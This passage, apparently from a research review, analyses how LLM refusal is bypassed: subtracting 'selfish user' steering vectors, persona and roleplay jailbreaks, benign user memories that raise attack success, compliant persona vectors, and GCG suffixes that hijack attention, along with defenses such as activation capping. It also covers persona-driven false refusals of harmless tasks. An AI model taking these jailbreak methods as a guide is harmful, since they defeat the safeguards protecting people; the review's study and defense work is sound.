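The researchers compared these vectors with prompts that put all the statements about the user before the request. They also used both prompts and vectors to target refusal directly. The prompts stated that the model did or did not want to respond, and the vectors came from matching yes/no questions. The table gives the percentage of the 100 test requests that Llama answered in each case. Llama answered 39% when given the request alone. The researchers applied all steering at layer 13.

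| Target | Described in words | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish user | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Altruistic user | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Close-minded user | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Curious user | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Unlawful user | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Law-abiding user | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Coffee drinker | 42 | 45 | 40 |
| Refusing | 25 | 32 | 42 |
| Complying | 38 | 39 | 33 |

Subtracting the selfish vector raised the response rate to 53%, while the best attempt to suppress refusal directly reached 42%. Telling the model in words to comply had no effect. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the perceived user works better than suppressing refusal directly.

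Describing the user in words mostly made the model refuse more. Only the curious description raised the answer rate by more than a few points, and the researchers speculate that the model discounts users' claims about their own good character. The descriptions also made the model refuse harmless requests. On a set of only about ten harmless controls, Llama answered about 30% when the prompt described an unlawful user and about 10% when it described a man. It answered all of them when the researchers subtracted the selfish vector.

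The headline comparison is weak because the 3-point gain from subtracting refusal could be noise. With 100 requests, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the coffee vector, which was meant to be neutral, produced a larger gain. The selfish vector's swing from 23% to 53% is much harder to attribute to chance. But the altruistic vector had no effect in either direction, so the contrast between altruistic and selfish users comes entirely from the selfish vector.

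Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a weak intervention on refusal. They built their refusal vector from questions about refusing, rather than from harmful requests, and subtracted it at one layer. Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction at every layer and could get a smaller Llama 2 model to answer most harmful requests. The result from Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore shows only that one persona vector outperformed one refusal vector made in the same way, not that the perceived user matters more than refusal.

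The selfish vector and the refusal vector may not represent different things. At layer 13 their cosine similarity was 0.88, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so subtracting "selfish" also subtracts a lot of "refusing". Some of the similarity comes from the method, since the researchers found that vectors built around the answer "yes" resemble one another whatever the question. That may also be why adding "altruistic" and subtracting "selfish", which should mean nearly the same thing, gave 38% and 53%.

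The check on Gemma 7B gives little evidence that the traits themselves drive the effect. A request counted as answered if steering worked at any of the layers tried, so the rates are higher overall. The selfish vector made almost no difference (59% when added, 61% when subtracted), and the power-seeking vector had the opposite of the expected effect (79% and 58%). The coffee vector, a control, gave 78% and 58%, a bigger gap than the altruistic vector's 81% and 64%.

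### Why layer 13

The researchers steered at every second layer from 5 to 39 in the 40-layer model, and the effect was strongest at layer 13. They attribute this to the early layers still processing the input's meaning and the late layers predicting the next token. The vectors for refusing and complying give this explanation some support. They have opposite meanings but pointed in nearly the same direction in the early layers, where their shared wording dominates. They diverged until layer 15 and then converged again.

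Layer 13 is a third of the way through the network, early enough for steering to change how the model interprets the request before later layers produce a refusal. But earlier work found the same layer good for steering Llama 2 13B towards many kinds of behaviour, so it may just be a convenient place to intervene in this model.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried skipping the later layers when the model chose its first token. The response rate rose from 39% to about 56% when they counted success at any layer after 13, and they infer that different layers block different requests. But the best single layer gave only 40%, so most of the gain came from making many attempts at each request.

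### Reading an activation by moving it into another prompt

To find out why the selfish vector worked, the researchers used a technique from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. It gets a language model to put one of its own activations into words:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the vector h for one token at one layer.
2. If necessary, transform the vector with a function f, for example to fit a different model.
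3. Start running a second prompt, which asks for a description of a placeholder token.
4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's vector with f(h), then let the model finish. The text it generates is the description.

The second prompt contains none of the original text, so anything specific to that text must have come through the saved vector. In one demonstration, as the model processed the last word of "Alexander the Great" through successive layers, the technique gave "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression" and finally Alexander the Great. According to the paper, though, the layers after the replacement can also add information.

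In *Who's asking?*, the researchers added or subtracted the selfish vector at layer 13 while the model processed a request. They then moved the last token's activation into a prompt that asked for the user's motivation. With the vector subtracted, the model gave innocent descriptions, such as that a user who wanted misinformation about a current event was writing a "fictional study" to make readers think critically. With the vector added, the descriptions tended towards bad motives or broke off into warnings. One question asked how to sell products similar to popular brands without infringing trademarks. With the vector subtracted, the model said the user wanted to respect intellectual property, but this largely restates the question and is weak evidence of a charitable reading.

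The researchers then made the test numerical, by having the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad":

score = (p_good − p_bad) / (p_good + p_bad)

They subtracted the unsteered model's score from the steered model's. For instance, if steering moved the two probabilities from 2% each to 3% and 1%, the score would rise from 0 to 0.5. "Good" was more likely when they subtracted the selfish vector than when they added it, so the pattern does not depend on a few hand-picked examples.

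### Does the charitable reading cause the answer?

A charitable reading could make the model comply, or the same change in the activations could cause both. The Patchscopes results can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is somewhat unclear what Patchscopes descriptions reflect. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes on factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Its average accuracy was 0.38, while the same model scored 0.64 when it read the original text without seeing any activations. They also found that descriptions often reflect what the describing model knows, even when the model under study lacks that knowledge.

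This criticism applies only partly to the comparison in *Who's asking?*, because the researchers used the same request whether they added or subtracted the vector. But the activation they moved contained the selfish vector, so a description of a user with bad motives might only describe that vector, whether or not the model used it to interpret the request.

A newer experiment edits the suspected cause more directly. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation and recorded its probabilities. Next they trained one matrix, A, to compress the conversation's activation into 128 numbers, and another, B, to write those numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation:

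u = A·h, then h′ = h_copy + B·u

The researchers trained the copy to give the same answers about the user as the original. Changing u therefore changes what the model assumes about the user without changing the text. When the researchers changed the user's inferred intent this way but kept the same harmful request, the model's refusals changed.

This is good evidence that the inferred intent, along with the request itself, affects whether a model refuses. However, the edits sometimes changed other attributes too. In Llama, steering flipped the intended attribute in 78% of tests and other attributes in 37%, compared with 13% for a random vector. The study also does not show that the selfish vector of 2024 worked through inferred intent. Testing that would require subtracting the vector while holding the inferred intent at its usual value, and checking whether the extra answers disappeared.

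Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that stated the user's attributes. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the attributes. Models seem to represent stated attributes differently from inferred ones, which may help explain why descriptions and vectors behaved so differently in 2024.

Ordinary background details can raise compliance without any steering. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked chat models the same harmful questions with and without access to harmless memories of a user's earlier conversations about hobbies, work and plans. Each of the five memory systems they tested retrieved three memories per question. With memories, the attack success rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3% for GPT-4o, and from 9.0% to between 21.4%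 and 30.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It rose less for GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to at most 29.7%.

Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation, because the memories suggest an innocent reason for the request. To test the idea, they added further harmless conversations on a single theme, such as illness or money trouble. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the question's subject, and otherwise stayed level or fell. Extra text alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Making the model check for this kind of reasoning before answering also reduced harmful answers. This fits the explanation, but a prompt to reflect might reduce harmful answers whatever their cause.

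### Demographic personas and false refusals

What a model assumes about the user might also lead it to refuse requests it should answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured these false refusals using 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. They tested 16 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness.

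The study's prompts asked how, say, "a Muslim person" would label a text. The persona is therefore a third person whose judgement the model has to predict, not the user or a character the model adopts. So the study can't contradict *Who's asking?*, which concerned the user. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) examines personas that the model itself adopts, and reports that they too can increase refusals of harmless requests.

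Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas affect refusals less as models become more capable. On the offensiveness task, the false refusal rate was 87.4% for Llama2-13B, 23.5% for Llama3-8B and 0.1% for Llama3.2-3B. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, it fell from 17.3% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. But for Gemma it rose, from 0.2% in the first 7B model to 13.2% in Gemma2-9B.

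"Newer" describes this trend better than "more capable", since the Llama model with almost no refusals is also one of the smallest. Most of the drop in Llama has little to do with personas, because Llama2-13B refused about 75% of the time with no persona in the prompt, and the personas added 12 points. But in Gemma2-9B, almost all the refusals came from the persona. Across the whole experiment, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing of the prompt. In an early version of the abstract, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggested that previous work had overestimated persona effects, but they left this out of the published workshop version.

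Some of the answers counted as refusals may have been ordinary replies. The researchers counted any answer that began with "no" and a comma or full stop, but many of their prompts asked whether a certain person would label a text in a certain way, and "no" is a reasonable reply to that question. They did not check the counts against human judgements. The format of the prompt also mattered a great deal in some models. Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that left the form of the answer open, and Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0%. If the three formats were about equally common, as the sampling was designed to ensure, these open-ended prompts account for nearly all the refusals in both models. Neither model refused much without a persona, so a refusal required both a persona and an open-ended question. Telling the model to answer only with the label was enough to prevent it.

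## The character the model is playing

The model persona is the character the model is playing. By default, this is the Assistant, the polite and helpful character that developers train chat models to play. A prompt can change the model persona as well as who seems to be asking. For example, it might tell the model to speak as a pirate, a tutor or a professional criminal. Many familiar jailbreaks work by describing a character who would happily give the forbidden answer.

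In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They built on persona vectors, which they credit to Chen and colleagues (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that tracks one trait of the model's character, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers can measure it to monitor the trait, or steer with it to strengthen or weaken the trait. Lu and colleagues applied the idea to whole characters.

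### Hundreds of characters, one main axis

Lu and colleagues used another language model to help write 275 characters, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per character. A language-model judge discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role and separated those that played the character fully from those in which the model still described itself as an AI. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get each character's vector.

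Next they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then further directions at right angles, in decreasing order of variation. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end of the first component, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The characters ranked very similarly along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, while the later components differed more between models.

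On a scale from 0 to 1 that covers all the characters, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the leading component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The leading component therefore seems to measure how much the current character resembles the Assistant. The analysis did not use the Assistant's position, so the method did not guarantee this result, although a different list of characters might have produced a different leading component.

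For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

a = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played characters

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading component was above 0.71 in all three models. The researchers recommend this version because the leading component is less dependable. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest.

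The axis seems to exist in some form before chat training. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's role-playing answers through the pretrained-only version of the model, they got nearly the same leading component (cosine similarity 0.93). Some similarity is expected, since both versions processed the same text. But the researchers also steered two pretrained models towards the Assistant and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. The Assistant may be partly a blend of helpful human characters from the training text.

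### Steering away from the Assistant

A chat model that is told to play a lawyer or a debugger usually does the work while still calling itself an AI. Lu and colleagues gave models 50 such roles and asked them questions like "What is your name?" while steering them away from the Assistant persona. In the role of a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen without steering, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented non-human ones. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

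The researchers then tested whether the axis affects jailbreaks. They used 1,100 pairs, each with a persona prompt and a question, from an earlier dataset by Shah and colleagues, covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases with the persona prompt, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. A language model judged the responses and agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 answers.

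That effect is much larger than the effect of a famous name or a description of the user, but the persona changes the goal as well as the framing. Some of the questions are harmless on their own. For example, a question about effective ways to reduce a business's overhead costs becomes a request for illegal advice only because the prompt casts the model as a business owner who evades tax. Such questions would be expected to get few harmful answers without the persona, so part of the gap reflects the change in what is being requested.

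Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly because the models gave harmless answers instead. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Refusals became only slightly more common in some of the models. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers slightly, but the rate was already too high to rise much.

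Distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. Across 2,750 first turns, position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and how much occurs then depends heavily on the character that replaces it.

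### Limiting how far the model can move

Constant steering pushes every answer, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore tried a conditional version, which they call activation capping. It sets a floor τ on the projection along the axis v, here scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the method sets a minimum, τ, for the projection h·v. Suppose τ = 5. If the projection is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection rises to 5.

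The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which is close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. A floor that high will probably alter many ordinary tokens too, so the effect on general ability needs checking. Capping a single layer did too little. The best results came from capping a range of fairly late layers, 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

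With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. This is a relative reduction, so a model that started at 80% would still give harmful answers to about 32% of the prompts. The researchers chose the settings based on scores on these same jailbreaks and the ability tests, so the reduction on new jailbreaks might be smaller. Capping along the leading component instead of the Assistant Axis was less effective.

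Lu and colleagues report no overall loss of ability on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved scores slightly. But none of these benchmarks tests acting or fiction, where holding the model near its default character is most likely to hurt performance. In one mildly reassuring transcript, a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and the capped model still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

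In the uncapped version of that conversation, Qwen began far from the Assistant and gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection rose back to its usual range. In half of the reruns, Qwen then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport. A few ordinary requests had weakened the persona prompt's effect, even though the prompt was still in the conversation.

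A larger analysis supports this. Lu and colleagues used 15,000 messages per model, from conversations in which another language model played the user, to predict where the next answer would fall on the axis. The content of the latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's earlier position therefore seems to matter less than what the user has just asked, though the two are hard to separate completely because the messages depend on the earlier conversation. Requests for code and editing kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own consciousness moved them away from it without any attempt at a jailbreak.

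### A compliant persona and the refusal direction

Persona prompts can make a model refuse far less often without making it give many more harmful answers. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that optimised persona prompts cut GPT-4o-mini's refusals on AdvBench from 98.7% to 1.3%. Harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%, though the increase was larger when the researchers combined the prompts with other attacks.

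Zhong and Li found a similar gap when they steered two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, towards a compliant persona. To build the persona vector, they wrote eight instructions telling the model to answer everything fully and directly, and eight telling it to evade, lecture and refuse. They paired each instruction with 15 questions and kept about 200 examples of each kind. They then averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for each set and subtracted one average from the other.

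One side of this contrast consists of instructions to refuse, so the vector may represent willingness to answer as much as a character. Zhong and Li showed that vectors built the same way for other traits had the expected effects. For example, steering towards "hostile" made answers more hostile, and steering towards "patient" had roughly the opposite effect. They did not run that check on the compliant vector.

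As described earlier, adding this vector at layer 20 nearly ended Llama's refusals but left more than half of its answers degenerate. It also cut Qwen's refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%. An answer counts as "degenerate" if it contains no refusal phrase and neither of two safety judges flags it as harmful. The category can therefore include coherent answers that avoid the harmful part of the request, like the harmless redirections that Lu and colleagues saw. Two other results suggest that not all degenerate answers are gibberish. Without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's answers already fell into this category, and steered Llama stayed coherent on all 50 harmless test prompts.

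The simplest explanation for the lost refusals would be cancellation, with the compliant vector acting as the refusal direction with its sign reversed. The cosine similarity between the two would then be near −1. At layer 20 it was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. If the added vector has length L, it changes the projection on the refusal direction by

change = L × cos θ

If the added vector has length 10, a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction lowers the projection onto that direction by only 1.8, compared with 10 for a cosine of −1. Nearly all of the vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it would need a length of about 56 to cancel a refusal signal of size 10.

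This is evidence against the two vectors lying on one axis, but it doesn't fully exclude cancellation. A long enough vector can cancel a weak enough signal even if the two are nearly perpendicular, and Zhong and Li do not report how large the refusal projection was under steering. A cosine of −0.18 is also far from zero in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The compliant vector therefore does oppose refusal to some extent, as Zhong and Li acknowledge in their appendix.

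They also built an Assistant Axis for each of their models, following Lu and colleagues. The compliant vector's cosine similarity with this axis was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so a model can apparently become more compliant without becoming much less like the Assistant. The refusal direction was also nearly unrelated to the axis (−0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen), which fits the finding that steering towards the Assistant mostly produced harmless answers instead of refusals.

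### Does the persona block the expression of refusal?

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts at the last of the three stages of refusal. On this account, the model still produces a signal to refuse, but the late layers do not turn it into refusal text. Their evidence comes from adding the compliant vector at layer 20 and then trying to restore refusals by either removing the persona direction or adding the refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful prompts that each model refused.

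| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| The same, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| The same, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| The same, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| The same, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| The same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |
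| The same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| The same, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| The same, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |

Zhong and Li infer from the removal results that the persona works in a narrow band of late layers, since removal succeeds at layers 20 and 22 and fails at 18. But the choice of injection layer explains much of this pattern. Removal at layer 18 happens before the vector has entered the network, so it can't take the vector out. At layer 20, the code adds the vector and then removes the same direction straight away. Writing d for the persona direction at length 1 and α for the strength of the injection:

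(h + αd) − ((h + αd)·d)d = h − (h·d)d

The result is the ordinary activation with its component along d removed, and it doesn't depend on the steering strength α. A refusal rate close to normal shows that the removal worked, but it gives almost no evidence about how the persona suppresses refusal.

Layer 22 is more informative because two more layers have processed the injected vector by then. Removing the persona direction there still recovered 88% of the refusals that Llama had lost, and it made Qwen refuse slightly more than it had without steering. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, so most of the effect must still have depended on the persona direction. Removing it at layer 24 recovered only about half of the lost refusals in Llama and a sixth in Qwen, presumably because the intervening layers had already passed the effect on in other forms. These results are good causal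 evidence that late layers can use the persona direction to suppress refusal.

It is weaker evidence that the persona blocks expression. A vector added at layer 20 cannot change what earlier layers have already computed from the prompt, so the design would have missed any effect on the detection of harm. The persona might shrink the refusal signal, or it might leave the signal at full strength and stop later layers from acting on it. Measuring the projection on the refusal direction in layers above 20 would help distinguish these explanations. Adding the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 partly worked, which fits both, because the extra signal could make up for a loss or overcome a partial block.

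Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not bring refusals back, which Zhong and Li take as further evidence that the suppression happens later in the network. But the judges gave very different ratings to the model's answers in that condition. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 98.1% of Llama's answers as unsafe, while the average StrongREJECT score was 0.8%. A third judge, GPT-4o, rated the leakage of harmful information at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. Zhong and Li count an answer as a bypass if it contains no refusal phrase and either Llama Guard or StrongREJECT flags it, so their bypass rate of 95.8% depends almost entirely on Llama Guard.

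The early addition may simply have disrupted the model. In separate experiments, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found that Llama Guard counted broken, repetitive text as successful attacks. One of Zhong and Li's own results also suggests disruption. Llama refused 85.9% of the prompts when they removed the persona direction at layer 22, but only 31.9% when they also added the refusal direction at layer 14. A stronger refusal signal should not reduce refusals. Zhong and Li accept that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on removing the persona direction.

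The problem with the late additions is instead that refusal phrases and Llama Guard's ratings often conflict. With the refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24, 65.5% of Llama's answers contained a refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard flagged 53.7% of all the answers as unsafe. Only 24.6% were bypasses, so at least 29% of the answers must have contained a refusal phrase and still been flagged as unsafe. Some of these may have begun with an apology and then complied. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 produced no such conflict, since the bypass rate and the Llama Guard rate were both 10.2%, which is another reason to give that result the most weight.

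Zhong and Li steered the activations in every condition and kept the same standard system prompt, so none of the conditions used a persona prompt as the attack. A written persona is present from the first layer and could interfere with the detection of harm, which a vector added at layer 20 cannot do.

### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together

Bosco and Srinivasan used roleplay prompts, mainly on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They built a persona direction from the change in activations when roleplay text surrounds a harmful request, and a refusal direction in the usual way from harmful and harmless requests. They measured both directions at the output of a layer's main block, just before the model adds that output to the residual stream.

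The first intervention only strengthened refusal, by adding the refusal direction at several layers whenever a probe classified the prompt as harmful. This cut attack success from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictate the start of the answer, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framings. It was less effective against roleplay, where attack success fell from 81.5% to 30.0%.

The answers to the roleplay prompts suggest why. With refusal strengthened, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before. But 28 answers then explicitly turned back towards compliance, for instance by disclaiming support for illegal activity and then giving a guide. Bosco and Srinivasan think the roleplay text keeps restoring the character as the model writes, overriding a refusal that has already begun. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases near the start would miss the return to compliance.

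They then intervened on both directions at a single layer. The table gives the attack success rate for roleplay.

| | Persona left alone | Persona suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal left alone | 81.5% | 79.5% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38.0% | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona on its own produced only a 2-point drop, which could easily be noise with about 200 requests. Once refusal was stronger, the same suppression removed another 20.5 points. So the persona does not seem to be the only thing holding refusal back in this model. Suppressing it helps when the refusal signal is strong, which fits the idea that the persona affects what the model does with that signal. Llama Guard was again the judge, but here it agreed with the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of the answers, and its few errors made the attacks look more successful than they were.

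A second, stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B, an ordinary transformer, produced the same pattern. Attack success was 97.0% with no intervention, 77.0% with refusal strengthened, 96.0% with the persona suppressed, and 5.0% with both. The researchers intervened on the output of the attention blocks, where the refusal and persona directions were almost at right angles (cosine −0.02). When they repeated the combined intervention in the residual stream, attack success was 100%. The cosine there was 0.76, so suppressing the persona also removed much of the added refusal.

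That positive cosine seems to contradict Zhong and Li's result. Both teams studied Llama-3.1-8B. In its residual stream, Bosco and Srinivasan report cosines of 0.52 to 0.65 between the persona and refusal vectors, while Zhong and Li report −0.18. The results probably differ because the teams computed their persona vectors differently. Zhong and Li contrasted instructions to comply with instructions to refuse, which should give a vector that opposes refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan compared harmful requests with and without a roleplay wrapper, and the wrapper may contain text that resembles a harmful request.

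A positive cosine means that the roleplay text raises the average projection on the refusal direction in the residual stream. Mistral often complied with these prompts anyway, which would suggest that the refusal signal is present but does not lead to a refusal. But the direction might reflect harm more than refusal, and strengthening it in the residual stream tended to produce broken text instead of refusals, so it may not capture the signal that controls the answer. At the block output of Falcon-Mamba, the cosine was −0.30, so roleplay seems to weaken the signal there. Personas may therefore suppress refusal in different ways in different models.

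The combined intervention's effect also depended on the model and the attack. Against ordinary roleplay on Mistral, it only reduced attack success from 86.0% to 51.0%. In another test, strengthening refusal alone raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0%. The combined intervention failed on two other models, a recurrent network and a hybrid of attention and state-space layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the stronger persona attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time without any intervention, which left almost no room for improvement.

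## Which parts of a prompt the answer draws on

A persona description is usually only one part of the prompt, which also contains the request, often a system prompt, and the fixed tokens of the chat template. To support a claim that the persona "dominates" the answer, researchers need to measure how much of the answer comes from each part. They have used several methods, which don't always give the same result.

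### How measures of dominance can disagree

The attention block in each layer has several heads that work in parallel. When a head updates a token, it gives that token and every earlier one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies a vector from each token by that token's weight and adds the results to the residual stream.

The simplest measure of a span's dominance is its share of attention, but this ignores the information the attention head takes from the span. A span's contribution includes that information by multiplying each attention weight by the corresponding value vector. The third measure, the effect of removal, is how much the output changes without the span.

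In an invented example, one attention head at the last token of a prompt attends to a greeting, a persona description and a harmful request. Each of these parts has a vector whose first number represents tone and whose second represents refusal. The model refuses if the total refusal signal is above 0.5.

| Span | Attention | Vector collected | Weighted vector | Share of contribution | Refusal signal if removed |
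|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.18 | 1 |
| Persona | 0.3 | (8, 0) | (2.4, 0) | 0.72 | 1 |
| Request | 0.1 | (0, 10) | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 |

The greeting gets the most attention and the persona contributes the most, but only removing the request changes whether the model refuses. In a real model, removing a span would also redistribute its attention over the others, which would change the numbers here but not which removal affects refusal.

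Comparing attention to a short cue and a long text also depends on whether one adds up the attention weights in each span or averages them. Suppose each token in a 5-token cue gets a weight of 0.02 and each token in a 200-token procedure gets 0.003. The cue gets nearly seven times as much attention per token, but the procedure gets six times as much in total (0.60 against 0.10). The prompt's effect on attention is therefore unclear from the statement "the model attends more to the cue" unless one knows which measure is meant.

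### Attention share and attack success

*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that successful jailbreaks reduce the model's attention to the harmful request. For two types of attack, the researchers masked a growing proportion of the optimised tokens in a successful jailbreak prompt, gradually turning it back into a failed one. Across four models, attention to the request was lower where the attack success rate was higher. But attention weights add up to 1, so any increase in attention to the rest of the prompt lowers the request's share, whether or not the lower share is why the attack works.

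Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, applied a similar measure to ordinary wording. They split each of 2,134 harmful benchmark requests into a style phrase, such as "create a list of", and the harmful subject. The attack success rate was higher with the style phrase in 32 of 36 models. For every model but one, they averaged attention weights over all heads and layers and compared the average weight on a style token with that on a subject token. Models that put relatively more weight on the style phrase tended to show a larger rise in attack success (rank correlation 0.456).

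This correlation across models is moderate, and it doesn't show that attention to the phrase causes the harmful answers. Mistral models were generally high on both measures and Gemma models low on both, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between model families. It did not appear on two of the seven benchmarks. Removing the phrase also often leaves only the name of something dangerous, with no clear request, so the goal may have changed along with the framing.

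### Short strings that take over the end of the prompt

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) provides the best evidence that a short span of the prompt can dominate the answer. The paper studies GCG, an attack that uses automated search to find a short, unintelligible string and appends it to a harmful request. The researchers produced 1,200 of these strings for Gemma2-2B, each optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. They call the share of requests on which a string works its universality. Most strings had a universality above 2%, and the strongest reached 20% to 60%.

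To find how a string affects the answer, the researchers first took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the string to different parts of the text that follows it. Blocking attention to the template tokens just before the answer made the attack fail almost every time, while blocking other paths only occasionally did. Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction at these same template tokens. The path still mattered when the researchers wrote a compliant opening for the model, so the string does more than get the model to produce such an opening.

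The researchers also ran the test in reverse, taking failed attacks and replacing the attention output at the template tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So the information that reaches those few tokens is usually enough for the attack to work, as well as necessary.

To measure dominance, Ben-Tov and colleagues used contribution. Let c be the sum of all the weighted vectors that a layer's heads bring from one span to the last template token, and let Y be the sum over all spans. The span's dominance score is

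D = (c · Y) / (Y · Y)

The spans' scores add up to 1. This formula gave the shares in the invented example, where the total is Y = (3, 1) and the persona's score is (2.4 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 10 = 0.72.

On 30 harmful requests, the researchers compared the GCG strings with other prompt endings, including random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handcrafted jailbreak instructing the model to open cooperatively. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG strings scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind of ending. The request's contribution fell sharply. In one example, it began to fade after about layer 7, and the string dominated after layer 15.

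Strings with higher dominance scores also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 strings, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and universality was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The trend held when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts the model refused, so a high score isn't just a by-product of success. Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between strings unexplained.

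Finally, they tried to suppress the effect by shrinking some of the weighted vectors that pass from the user's message to the template tokens. They reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require identifying which part of the message is the attack. The table gives the attack success rate on a set of GCG prompts and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both in percent.

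| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |

Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions, fell by at most 2.2 points. The attack therefore depends mostly on a small number of strong connections that the model mostly doesn't need for ordinary prompts.

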